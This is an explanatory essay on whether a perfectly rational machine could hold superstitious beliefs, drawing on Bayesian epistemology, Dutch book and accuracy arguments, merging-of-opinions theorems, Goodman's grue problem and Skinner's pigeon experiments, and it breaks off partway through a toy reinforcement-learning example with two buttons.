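# Whether rational artificial agents would hold superstitious or irrational beliefs

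## What superstition is and what rationality is supposed to prevent

A superstition is a false belief, unsupported by the holder's evidence, that one thing causes or foretells another. Rationality, in the everyday sense, means believing and acting for good reasons. The two look incompatible, so people often assume that a perfectly rational machine could not be superstitious. For example, *Cursed for life?*, a student's blog post, states that humans have many superstitions and robots have no need of them. The technology site The Next Web (2018) went further and described a machine with unbounded rationality as borderline omniscient. According to Scientific American, superstition is clearly irrational, yet a 2024 psychology study suggests that very few people are wholly free of it.

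Whether the assumption is true depends on what "perfectly rational" means. If it means omniscient, the assumption is true but useless, since no machine will ever know every cause. A better definition is believing only what the evidence supports. This makes the assumption true by definition, but it leaves open what the evidence supports when there is little of it, what evidence the machine's own choices will bring in, and whether anyone can build a machine that meets the standard. Many economists and AI researchers instead use "rational" to mean choosing effective means to one's goals, which implies nothing about the machine's beliefs without further argument. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveys the definitions used across AI, economics, philosophy and psychology and finds none that serves every purpose.

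### Mistakes, lucky guesses, superstitions and habits

An honest mistake is a false belief that the evidence supports. A delivery robot that has crossed a bridge on a thousand mornings expects to cross it on the next. If the bridge closed overnight and nobody told the robot, it is wrong but has reasoned well. Even Carr, who defends norms of belief that no human can satisfy in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, does not count a lack of omniscience as irrational. One of her reasons is that a rule requiring belief in every truth defeats itself. If you are uncertain of some truth, the rule requires you to believe it and also to believe that you are uncertain of it. But once you believe it, you are no longer uncertain, so the second belief is false.

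A belief can also be true without any evidence to support it. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of irrational intelligence*, Trask gives the example of Jewish ritual hand-washing, which people practised for thousands of years before germ theory because scripture required it, and which tended to keep them healthier. Trask remarks that a certain kind of rationalist would call this superstition. The example is imperfect, because if a practice's followers visibly fare better, that is some evidence for it, even if nobody can explain why it works. A clearer example is a man who bets on a horse because he dreamt of it, and wins. His belief that the horse would win was true but unsupported, and his belief that the dream foretold the win was a superstition.

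One baseball superstition is that stepping on the foul line, the chalk line at the edge of the field, brings a bad result. The philosopher Amber Griffioen uses such cases to define superstition in *Don't Step on the Foul Line* (2013). On her definition, a superstitious person believes in a false or highly improbable causal link between two events close together in time or space. The person must also care about the outcome, think it very uncertain, want control over it, make the causal error for that reason, and see the link as in some way magical. This is plausible for ballplayers, since even the best batters get a hit in only three tries out of ten. For machines, it would answer the question by definition, because a program with no anxieties and no notion of magic could never be superstitious, however mistaken its beliefs about causes.

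The word "superstition" can also be used too broadly. *Superstition in Retreat*, an essay on machine intelligence, applies it to the idea that no machine could duplicate human intelligence. That idea may well be false, but it is not a belief that one event causes another. If every false belief counts as superstition, then the robot at the bridge was superstitious too.

An agent behaves superstitiously when it repeats an action as if the action caused a result that it does not affect. The agent may not believe that the action works. A baseball player may hop over the foul line only because his teammates do, and Griffioen argues that such a player neither believes nor acts irrationally. She says the same of a batter who taps his bat on the plate to feel ready, though his case differs because the tapping does affect his concentration. In a 2005 survey of professional players by Burger and Lynn,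 which she cites, only 36.5 per cent of those who listed at least one superstition thought that it always or often had an impact. So a ritual is weak evidence of a belief even in humans. It is weaker evidence in a simple program, which can repeat a useless action without having anything we would call a belief about it.

### One gambler, three tests

Epistemic rationality is believing in proportion to one's evidence. The philosopher Thomas Kelly defines it as believing what is "strongly supported by one's evidence" and not believing what is improbable given that evidence (quoted in the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, 2011). Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's goals, given one's beliefs. Writers on AI safety use the same distinction. In *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, Luke Muehlhauser assigns epistemic rationality to logic and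 probability theory, and instrumental rationality to decision theory. He gives instrumental rationality some priority because he thinks the point of true beliefs is to help you get what you want. A third and disputed idea, the rationality of goals, is that a final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake, can itself be reasonable or unreasonable.

Suppose a gambler bets 100 coins a round on a fair coin toss, at even money, with a rabbit's foot in his pocket. He is certain that the foot improves his luck, though he has never kept a record, so he fails the epistemic test. He still passes the instrumental test, because he wants money, he expects the foot to help him win it, and carrying it costs him nothing.

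Even with correct beliefs, the same man could choose the wrong means to his end out of habit. He might know that the foot does nothing and still want only money, yet pay for a taxi to fetch the foot when he finds one evening that he has left it at home.

He might instead want to have the foot in his pocket when the coin lands for its own sake, and pay for the taxi for that reason, knowing that the foot does nothing. He would then pass both tests. Anyone who still finds him irrational is judging his goal, and philosophers disagree about whether goals can be rational or irrational. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, is part of this dispute.

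The first version of the gambler is harder to judge if he has to pay for the foot. Suppose he rents it for a coin a round and is sure that it earns him more than that. In the standard theory, as *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality* describes it, what an agent should do depends on its desires and its *rational* degrees of confidence, the ones it ought to have. If the gambler ought to have almost no confidence in the foot, the rent is a waste of money on that theory, and he fails both tests. If the calculation uses his actual beliefs instead, paying is the right choice and he still passes the instrumental test. Some of the disagreement over whether a rational agent can be superstitious comes from whether people use the agent's actual beliefs or the ones it ought to have.

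### Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and expected utility

Most of the exact work on the question treats belief as a matter of degree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains, a degree of belief, or credence, is a number between 0 and 1. The prior is the set of credences an agent has before it sees the evidence in question. When evidence E arrives, the agent drops every possibility that E excludes and rescales the rest so that they again sum to 1. For a hypothesis H, this comes to Bayes' rule:

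$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

The left side is the new credence in H. The right side contains the probability of the evidence if H is true, the prior credence in H, and the overall probability of the evidence.

Let H be the hypothesis that the rabbit's foot raises the gambler's chance of winning a round from 50 to 60 per cent, and suppose he starts with P(H) = 0.5. After one win, Bayes' rule gives him a new credence of (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.55. After ten wins in a row it reaches 0.86. A sceptic who started at one in a thousand, saw the same ten wins and applied the same rule has a credence of 0.006. Both have updated correctly, and their credences differ only because their priors did. Bayesians disagree about whether a coherent prior, one that obeys the rules of probability, can still be wrong.

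More evidence narrows the gap. Each win multiplies the odds on H by 1.2 and each loss multiplies them by 0.8, so a win and a loss together multiply them by 0.96. If the gambler plays another 200 rounds and wins half of them, his credence falls from 0.86 to about 0.09.

Expected utility connects credences to action. Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each weighted by its probability:

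$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where s runs over the ways the world might be. Count one coin as one unit. If the foot works, it is worth 20 coins a round, because it turns a fair bet into one that wins 60 times in a hundred. The gambler at 0.86 therefore values it at about 17 coins a round. The sceptic, at her original one in a thousand, values it at 0.02 coins. If someone charged one coin a round for the use of it, he would pay and she would not. If it were free she would take it as well, provided that she saw no equal chance of its bringing bad luck. Griffioen describes ballplayers who reason in this way, performing a ritual because it can't hurt, and calls it the "Baseball Wager" after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. So an agent can carry a charm while thinking it almost certainly worthless, and make no error in doing so.

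### Reward, policy and exploration

Three further terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. Reward is a number the program receives after acting that scores how well things went. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible history. "Always carry the foot" is a policy, and so is "carry it until you lose, then leave it at home for a week". Exploration is trying an action to learn what it does rather than for its expected reward.

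The gambler had no need to explore in the coin-toss example, because he knew that his chance without the foot was 50 per cent. At a slot machine with an unknown payout rate, he can't learn anything about the foot from his results with it in his pocket until he also has some results without it. If he values the foot at 17 coins a round, he expects a hundred rounds without it to cost him 1,700 coins. Whether that is worth paying depends on how long he means to play and how much he might save by learning the truth.

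Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi list random exploratory moves among the "irrational" behaviours that artificial agents use to increase their reward. Such a move can be called irrational only if it is judged by itself. As part of a policy, giving up a little reward now to learn something useful is instrumentally rational.

### Ideal agents, limited machines and trained systems

"A rational machine" can mean at least three different things, and whether such a machine would hold superstitious or irrational beliefs may depend on which meaning is used.

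The ideal agent exists only in theory. It has unlimited computing power, sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, holds credences of unlimited precision and updates them instantly. It still lacks information, so it can make honest mistakes. Carr argues that the standards this agent meets also apply to real believers, who fall short of them. Her opponents reply that people are not obliged to do what they cannot do.

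Real machines have limited processing power, memory and time. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi set out four possible goals for a designer, as distinguished by Stuart Russell, co-author with Peter Norvig of a standard AI textbook. Perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. Calculative rationality means computing what would have been the best action, possibly too late, like a chess program that finds the winning move after its clock has run out. Bounded rationality, an idea of the economist Herbert Simon, means settling for the first option that is good enough. Bounded optimality means doing at least as well as any other agent could with the same computing resources. A machine might keep a false causal belief because it never had time to check it. It would then fall short of perfect rationality, but it may still be boundedly optimal.

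The same survey relays an older argument against perfect machine rationality, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The argument is that some propositions can be neither proved nor disproved, so there will always be problems a machine cannot solve. This has little bearing on superstition, because a machine that leaves an undecidable question open has no false belief about it.

A trained system, such as a large language model, differs from both. Engineers do not write Bayes' rule into it, but adjust its internal numbers until its output fits a vast body of human text. They usually then adjust the numbers further using ratings and rewards. Trask contrasts this with the AI of the 1960s and 1970s, which was meant to be a system of logical rules in which everything could be proved. In Trask's account, AI began to work only when it started to learn "like a tradition". Traditions pass on useful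 practices such as hand-washing, but also superstitions such as the unlucky number thirteen. Riegler (2007) observed in *Superstition in the machine* that designers generally build artificial cognitive systems to discover patterns, and such systems can find patterns that are not there.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that language models look irrational partly because people judge them by measures other than the ones their training optimised. That explains a good deal, but a model that treats a coincidence as a cause is still wrong, whatever its training rewarded.

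### What it takes for a machine to believe something

Superstition in the strict sense requires belief, and philosophers disagree about what belief is. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalist accounts, which treat a belief as an inner state that represents how things are, from dispositionalist accounts, which define it by how the holder behaves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the representationalist view and treats whether AI systems have such states as largely an empirical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) turns a third view, interpretationism, into a test. On this test, a system has certain beliefs if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Some rationality is therefore a condition of having any beliefs, including superstitious ones. An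 agent with a few false and unsupported beliefs can still pass, but one whose actions fit no stable set of beliefs can at most show superstitious behaviour.

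## From 1926: what the rules of probability forbid and what they allow

In the late 1920s Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently proposed that a rational believer is coherent, meaning that their degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and died in 1930, before it was published. De Finetti set out the theory at length in 1937, and Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, thinks de Finetti had not yet read Ramsey by then.

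Ramsey was arguing against John Maynard Keynes, who held that a body of evidence stands in a logical relation to each hypothesis and so fixes one degree of belief for every rational person. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive these relations, and he suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about them. Nobody claims to know how probable "that is blue" is given only "this is red", though such a simple case should be the easiest. He and de Finetti held instead that two perfectly reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of belief.

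Ramsey and de Finetti both measured belief by betting. You name a price for a ticket that pays one coin if some event happens. Another person then decides how many tickets to trade and whether you must buy or sell. Since you don't know which side you will be on, your safest course is to name the price you think fair, and that price is your degree of belief. Ramsey did not think this artificial, because "all our lives we are in a sense betting". When we go to the station, for instance, we bet that a train will run. De Finetti had his students post odds on Italian football matches. He invited the porter to join in, and Gillies reports that the porter nearly always did best.

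### A Dutch book, and an astrologer who avoids it

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Suppose an astrologer is 0.4 confident that a man born under Leo will win his chess game tonight, 0.3 confident that he will draw, and 0.5 confident that he will do one or the other. A bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays 100 coins on a win, for 40 coins, and one that pays 100 on a draw, for 30. He also buys from her, for 50, a ticket that pays 100 on a win or a draw. Each trade looks fair to her because the price matches her confidence. If the man wins or draws, she collects 100 coins on one of her tickets and pays out 100 on the one she sold. If he loses, no ticket pays. She therefore loses 20 coins whatever the result.

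Under the rules of probability, no probability is below zero, a logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that one or other of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. The astrologer broke the last rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how a bookmaker can exploit an agent who breaks any of these rules. It also gives the converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. If an agent's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees the agent a loss.

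The astrologer can therefore protect herself without giving up astrology. She is coherent if, for example, she is 0.7 confident of a win because Jupiter favours Leos this month, 0.2 confident of a draw, and 0.9 confident of one or the other. She can also coherently be 0.99 confident that Jupiter affects chess, provided that she is 0.01 confident that it doesn't and the rest of her opinions are consistent with these.

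She will probably still lose money. If the man wins half of such games, a ticket she buys for 70 coins pays 50 on average, so she loses an average of 20 a game, as much as the Dutch book cost her. Coherence protects her only from losses that a bookmaker could arrange by logic alone, and to profit from these tickets the bookmaker now has to know something about chess or about Jupiter.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the threat of a sure loss shows that incoherence is irrational. One objection is that an agent can refuse to bet. Alan Hájek pointed out that an incoherent agent who takes the other side of the same bets is sure to gain, though he also found a version of the argument that avoids this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an agent who is unmoved by the threat because she trusts her charms to keep her off the losing side. Christensen's *Preference-Based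 Arguments for Probabilism* (2001) objects that the betting arguments tie beliefs to preferences, which are not clearly a matter of epistemic rationality. Ramsey and de Finetti had a possible answer, since both saw incoherence as a kind of inconsistency and the sure loss as a symptom of it.

Coherence requires full confidence in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. If a complicated formula is a logical truth but someone has no idea whether it is, a confidence of 0.5 seems more reasonable for them than 1, yet only 1 is coherent. A machine with limited computing time is often in this position, so some incoherence in its beliefs need not be a sign of bad reasoning.

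### Accuracy in place of money

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued for the rules of probability without appealing to bets in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998). He considered how far an agent's credences are from the truth, counting a truth as 1 and a falsehood as 0. One common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squares of the gaps, so a lower score means greater accuracy.

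Someone who is 0.6 confident that it will rain and 0.6 confident that it won't gets a score of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, which is closer to the truth. Joyce proved that, given certain conditions on how to measure distance from the truth, for every incoherent set of credences there is another set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. Critics have disputed the conditions, but the argument does answer Christensen's complaint, because accuracy is plainly an epistemic aim.

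Joyce's objection does not apply to the astrologer. With 0.99 on Jupiter's influence and 0.01 on its absence, she scores 1.96 if there is no influence, which is nearly as bad as possible, and 0.0002 if there is. No other credences beat hers in both cases. A neutral 0.5 and 0.5 would do far better in the first case and far worse in the second, but she thinks the first very unlikely. By her own credences, her expected score is about 0.02, against 0.50 for the neutral position. She therefore expects her own opinions to be more accurate than anyone else's.

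### How evidence wears down belief in a charm

Subjective Bayesians, who follow Ramsey and de Finetti, rely on evidence to correct superstitions that coherence alone does not rule out. Suppose a robot knows that it succeeds at some task half the time. It considers only two hypotheses about a charm, H, which says that the charm raises its success rate to 75 per cent, and the alternative that the charm does nothing. It then makes 40 attempts with the charm attached and succeeds in 20.

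As with the gambler's rabbit's foot, each result multiplies the odds on H, here by 1.5 for a success (0.75 against 0.5) and by 0.5 for a failure (0.25 against 0.5). One of each multiplies them by 0.75, and 20 such pairs multiply them by

$$0.75^{20} \approx 0.003.$$

If the robot began with a credence of 0.99, its odds were 99 to 1. They are now about 0.31 to 1, which is a credence of 0.24. The table gives the same calculation for other starting credences and for longer runs in which half the trials are successes.

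| Prior credence in H | After 40 trials | After 80 trials | After 120 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | below 0.0000001 |
| 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.999999 | 0.9997 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even an agent that starts with a credence of 999,999 in a million gives up its belief within 120 trials. But an agent with a credence of exactly 1 never revises it, because Bayes' rule can't raise the probability of an alternative that starts at zero.

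How fast the odds fall depends on the size of the supposed effect. Trials would quickly expose a false claim that a charm adds 25 percentage points. If H put the gain at only one point, from 50 to 51 per cent, a success and a failure together would multiply the odds by 0.9996, and the robot would need about 28,800 trials to lower them as far as 40 trials did before. A rational machine could therefore keep a superstition about a small effect for a very long time. It could keep a superstition for ever if the belief stopped it from running the trials.

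A superstition can also survive by changing its form. Suppose the robot starts with a credence of 0.90 in H, 0.01 that the charm does nothing, and 0.09 that the charm works but a rival's curse exactly cancels it. After 20 successes in 40 trials, its credence in H has fallen to 0.03 and its credence in the curse has risen to 0.87. Its total credence that the charm has power has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.90. More trials like these will never lower it much further, because the curse and the powerless charm predict the same results, so the ratio of their credences stays at nine to one. To tell them apart, the robot would need a different experiment, such as one that it expects to lift the curse.

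### When disagreement must end

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that shared evidence brings some disagreements to an end. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for every possible infinite sequence of observations. Both agents see the same first n observations and update by Bayes' rule. Define the distance between them as the largest difference between the probabilities they now give to any event A in the future:

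$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

The theorem requires P to give some probability to every event to which Q gives some, as QuantEcon's lecture *Merging of Opinions* explains. Q then assigns probability one to the distance shrinking to zero. If the condition holds in both directions, both agents are certain in advance that they will come to agree. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement on what events are possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such agents as rational and "not too opinionated".

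The proof tracks the ratio of the probability that Q gave to the data so far to the probability that P gave to it. By P's expectations, the ratio's expected next value is always its present value. Because the ratio also cannot go below zero, it must eventually settle. The condition ensures that Q gives probability one to its settling at a number above zero. Once it has settled, new observations no longer favour either agent over the other, so the two must be making the same predictions.

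The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement takes. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who expects a coin to land heads 11 per cent of the time and an optimist who expects 89 per cent, though neither is certain. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, while the distance between their forecasts for the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. In about a third of 80 further runs, with each coin's bias drawn at random from the sceptic's prior, that distance was still at least 0.30 after 2,000 tosses.

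The theorem also does not guarantee that the agents' beliefs will be true. Its guarantee holds by the agents' own probabilities, and two agents who share a mistake may agree on it forever. *Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves a version that comes closer to checking forecasts against what happens. If two forecasters' predictions do not converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against his forecasts. A believer in charms and a sceptic whose predictions continue to differ therefore cannot both keep a good record.

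In either version, only the forecasts merge. The robot that believes in the cancelled charm comes to predict a success rate of 50 per cent, as the sceptic does, and so satisfies the theorem while keeping its superstition.

### Certainty, missing hypotheses and expected reversals

Without the condition, two agents can watch the same coin for ever and never agree. In an example from QuantEcon, one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 75 per cent of the time. Neither ever changes a forecast, and the distance between them stays at its maximum of 1. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule against such certainty and named it after Oliver Cromwell, who pleaded with the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. Coherence does not require the rule, and a machine can break it by accident. A program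 that stores credences as ordinary 64-bit numbers rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to 1, so a belief that close to certainty would become certain and stay there.

A machine can also reach a false belief because the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose the robot wears its charm at every attempt and improves through practice until it succeeds 65 per cent of the time. It considers only two possibilities, that the charm raises its success rate to 75 per cent or that the rate is still 50. Both are false, but 75 per cent fits the data better, and every hundred attempts multiply the odds in favour of the charm by about eight. If the robot initially gives the charm a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, after 500 attempts it is 97 per cent sure that it works, despite having made no error in its updating. This belief is a superstition if the robot had reason to think of practice and failed to,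 and an honest mistake otherwise.

A model that is nearly right sometimes gives beliefs that are nearly right. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2019), in *Stability and Robustness in Misspecified Learning Models*, analyse a seller who learns about demand from sales. If the seller overestimates by 10 per cent how steeply demand falls as the price rises, his estimate of the underlying level of demand settles about 5 per cent too high.

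In their next example, a woman learns about her own ability from good and bad feedback. She would get some good feedback whatever her ability, and she slightly underestimates how much. If feedback is free and her error is small enough, she still learns the truth. But if more precise feedback costs her anything, she becomes certain that she has the highest possible ability, whatever her real ability is. This happens even when someone with the correct figure would learn the truth at the same cost. As she grows more confident, she pays for less precise feedback, until her error outweighs the little information she still gets. Frick and colleagues prove that this happens however small the error is. Their result applies to particular kinds of learning problem, but it means there is no general guarantee that a small flaw in a machine's model will do only small harm.

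The remaining kind of failure comes from a problem David Hume raised in 1739, when he asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic does not justify this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Past success does not either, because an argument from past success already assumes that the future will resemble the past. A prior can therefore assign high probability to a reversal, and no observation made before the reversal is due will count against it.

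Nelson Goodman made the problem more exact in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the first implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that they will be blue.

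A charm can be like this too. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that its charm does nothing for a thousand trials and then raises the success rate to 75 per cent, and 0.1 to the hypothesis that it never does anything. A thousand trials with a 50 per cent success rate leave both credences unchanged, and the robot then expects to succeed on the next trial with probability 0.725. Forty more trials with 20 successes would cut the credence in the delayed hypothesis to 0.03, but a prior can also give some probability to later starting dates. If the robot gave even a small probability to the charm's never working, and the charm never does, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees that its forecasts will eventually become accurate, but the wait may be arbitrarily long.

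A more thorough prior has no such cure. The ordinary rule for learning a success rate, which Laplace proposed, gives the next success a probability of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) after s successes and f failures. Swap the two counts in the numerator:

$$P(\text{success next}) = \frac{f+1}{s+f+2}$$

A robot with this rule that has seen its charm fail in all 98 trials gives success on the next trial a probability of 0.99. The rule is coherent, since any rule that gives a probability to the next outcome after every possible history corresponds to some coherent prior. Telling the robot that it has been wrong every time might not change its forecast, because it takes a run of failures as a reason to expect success and could apply the same principle to its own forecasts.

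The merging theorem does not help, because this prior gives ten failures in a row a probability of about one in 40 million and endless failure a probability of zero. A designer could rule out the truth in this way without noticing, since no zero appears in the formula. One response is to use a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could produce.

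Goodman answered that we should project "green" rather than "grue" because people have long used "green" in successful predictions. Many Bayesians would say that simpler hypotheses deserve higher priors. Both answers add a requirement to coherence, since someone who starts with the opposite preference breaks no rule of probability.

### Whether evidence fixes one rational opinion

Philosophers disagree about whether such additions are requirements of reason or matters of taste. De Finetti's strict subjectivism allows any coherent prior. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one opinion rational, though most would not allow every coherent one. Defenders of uniqueness say that a body of evidence makes exactly one attitude to a claim rational. Objective Bayesians look for rules that would pick out the right prior, or at least narrow the choice. Evidentialists such as Earl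 Conee and Richard Feldman hold that whether an attitude is justified depends only on whether it fits the holder's evidence.

Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). If your evidence allows you to believe either that a defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, then studying it seems to give you no better chance of reaching the truth than taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Forming a belief by pill is obviously absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't allow both. A designer could actually do something like this to a machine, by choosing between two permitted priors at random.

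Miriam Schoenfield replied for the permissivists in *Permission to Believe* (2014). She argues that people weigh evidence by different standards, and that each person reasonably thinks her own standards more likely than others to lead to the truth, so she expects to do much better by reasoning with them than by taking the pill. This explains how two careful jurors could disagree without either thinking her own belief arbitrary. But the astrologer can say the same, since she also expects her own credences to be the most accurate. To exclude her, a permissivist has to say that some standards are unreasonable in themselves, and so accept part of White's position.

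Objective Bayesians have a harder time justifying particular numbers. An old rule, the principle of indifference, gives every possibility equal credence when no evidence favours one over another. If the possibilities are that the charm helps or that it doesn't, the rule gives 0.5 to its helping. If they are that it helps, does nothing or harms, the rule gives a third. Nobody has found a way to choose between such lists that all objective Bayesians accept. Ramsey's objection to Keynes, that people can't agree on what these supposed logical relations are, still applies here.

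A coherent machine could start out 99% confident that its charm works, with no evidence either way. If the charm does nothing, that belief is a superstition, because none of the machine's evidence supports it. A strict subjectivist must still call the machine rational, as long as it updates correctly when results come in. On that view, a perfectly rational machine can be superstitious, and it can stay superstitious forever if its prior is 1 or if it expects every run of failures to reverse. A moderate permissivist could call both a machine that starts at 0.01 and one that starts at 0.001 rational, but call the one that starts at 0.99 irrational.

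Defenders of uniqueness and evidentialists would call the machine irrational from the start, even if it calculates correctly. In their view, an ideally rational machine has no superstitions, but building one requires knowing which prior is correct. In practice, the dispute matters less for a machine that already knows a lot. A robot with a working knowledge of physics, and of how often charms have failed other people, has strong evidence against its own charm before the first trial. To keep its credence at 0.99, it would need a prior on which all this evidence is irrelevant. Such a prior can be coherent, but few permissivists other than the strictest subjectivists would defend it.

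## From 1948: rituals learned from accidental reward, in pigeons and in programs

An agent can learn a useless ritual without first believing in it, if rewards happen to arrive while it is performing the ritual. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner reported the classic case in 1948, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. He kept eight pigeons hungry, at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight, and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals, typically 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

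Six of the eight birds developed rituals so clearly defined that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had noticed little or none of this behaviour before the feedings began.

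Skinner's explanation was that a reward strengthens whatever the animal did just before it. If a bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears, it turns more often afterwards, so it is more likely to be turning when the hopper next appears. Turns that bring no food weaken the habit, so the process works best when feedings are close together. Skinner found intervals of 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so. Once a bird had learned a ritual, it kept performing it even when he lengthened the interval, in one case to two minutes.

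One pigeon's ritual began as a sharp movement of the head to the left and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left. After Skinner switched the feeder off, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. It started hopping again when the food came back. Skinner then let the habit die out a second time and restarted the feeder, but the bird began walking about the cage and never went back to hopping.

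Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who keeps twisting his arm after releasing the ball. He wrote that the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. This describes superstitious behaviour but leaves open whether a pigeon has any belief about that relation.

### What the pigeons were doing

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded the birds' behaviour in much more detail. Four of their pigeons got food whatever they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals that averaged eight seconds. Two of the birds had more than 100 daily sessions on a single schedule, with 64 feedings in each session. An observer pressed buttons to record which of 16 kinds of behaviour each bird showed in each second between feedings.

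Just after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. As the next feeding approached, each bird settled into one act and usually continued it until the food came. In all four birds, this act eventually became pecking at the wall that held the hopper. If accident had selected it, as Skinner's account holds, it should have differed from bird to bird.

The way the pecking began also counts against Skinner. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, and food followed this act more often than any other. By Skinner's rule, the food should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. In one bird, this happened between the seventh and eighth sessions, though the bird had never pecked in an earlier session.

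Staddon and Simmelhag thought most of the pecking was "stimulus substitution", an idea from Pavlov's work on conditioning. An animal responds to a signal for food much as it responds to the food itself. Pigeons peck at food, and here the signal was the time since the last meal. They cited an experiment by Williams and Williams (1969), in which pigeons went on pecking a lit key even though a peck cancelled the food that was about to arrive, which makes it hard to argue that food had strengthened the pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag admitted that their explanation did not cover every case, because other laboratories had seen rituals without pecking last for long periods.

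Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, used Skinner's timings with four pigeons and saw no pecking at the wall. The birds tended to walk away from the hopper after it closed, then return to step, bob and bump along the wall around it. The routine appeared within the first two sessions and was nearly the same in every bird, so Timberlake and Lucas thought it very unlikely that accidental rewards had produced it. They concluded that frequent food brings out the species' ordinary feeding behaviour. When they put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the birds circled it much as pigeons do when they forage on the ground. They also found that real rewards and earlier experience could modify the routine, within limits.

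Skinner was not persuaded. In *Upon Further Reflection* he wrote that he had repeated the demonstration many times in lectures and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable.

Skinner was right that pigeons perform useless routines when food arrives regardless of what they do, but his explanation has held up only in part. Although accidental rewards may affect the details of a routine, they can't explain why different birds converge on the same one. The pigeons in Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment had also learned when food was likely. The irregular schedule had no intervals between 13 and 21 seconds, and two birds pecked slightly less during part of that gap. A bird that pecks because it correctly expects food has made no mistake about causes. If that is what the pigeons were doing, they were less superstitious than the card players Skinner compared them to.

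### A program with two buttons

In a reinforcement learning program there is no doubt about whether reward strengthens actions, because the programmer has written the rule. Suppose a program presses one of two buttons, A or B, in each round, and gets a reward of 1 whichever it presses. It keeps an estimate V of what each button pays, and both estimates start at 0. After each press, it moves the estimate for that button a tenth of the way towards the reward:

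$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,(1 - V_{\text{old}})$$

After n presses of a button, the program's estimate for that button is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. Every press gives the same reward, so the estimate depends only on how often the program has pressed that button, and the button it has pressed more always has the higher estimate.

In nine rounds out of ten the program presses the button with the higher estimate, and in the tenth it picks at random in order to explore. It therefore presses its current favourite 95 per cent of the time. It breaks ties with a coin toss, so a toss decides the first press. If that press is A, a typical run goes like this:

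| Rounds | Presses of A | Presses of B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

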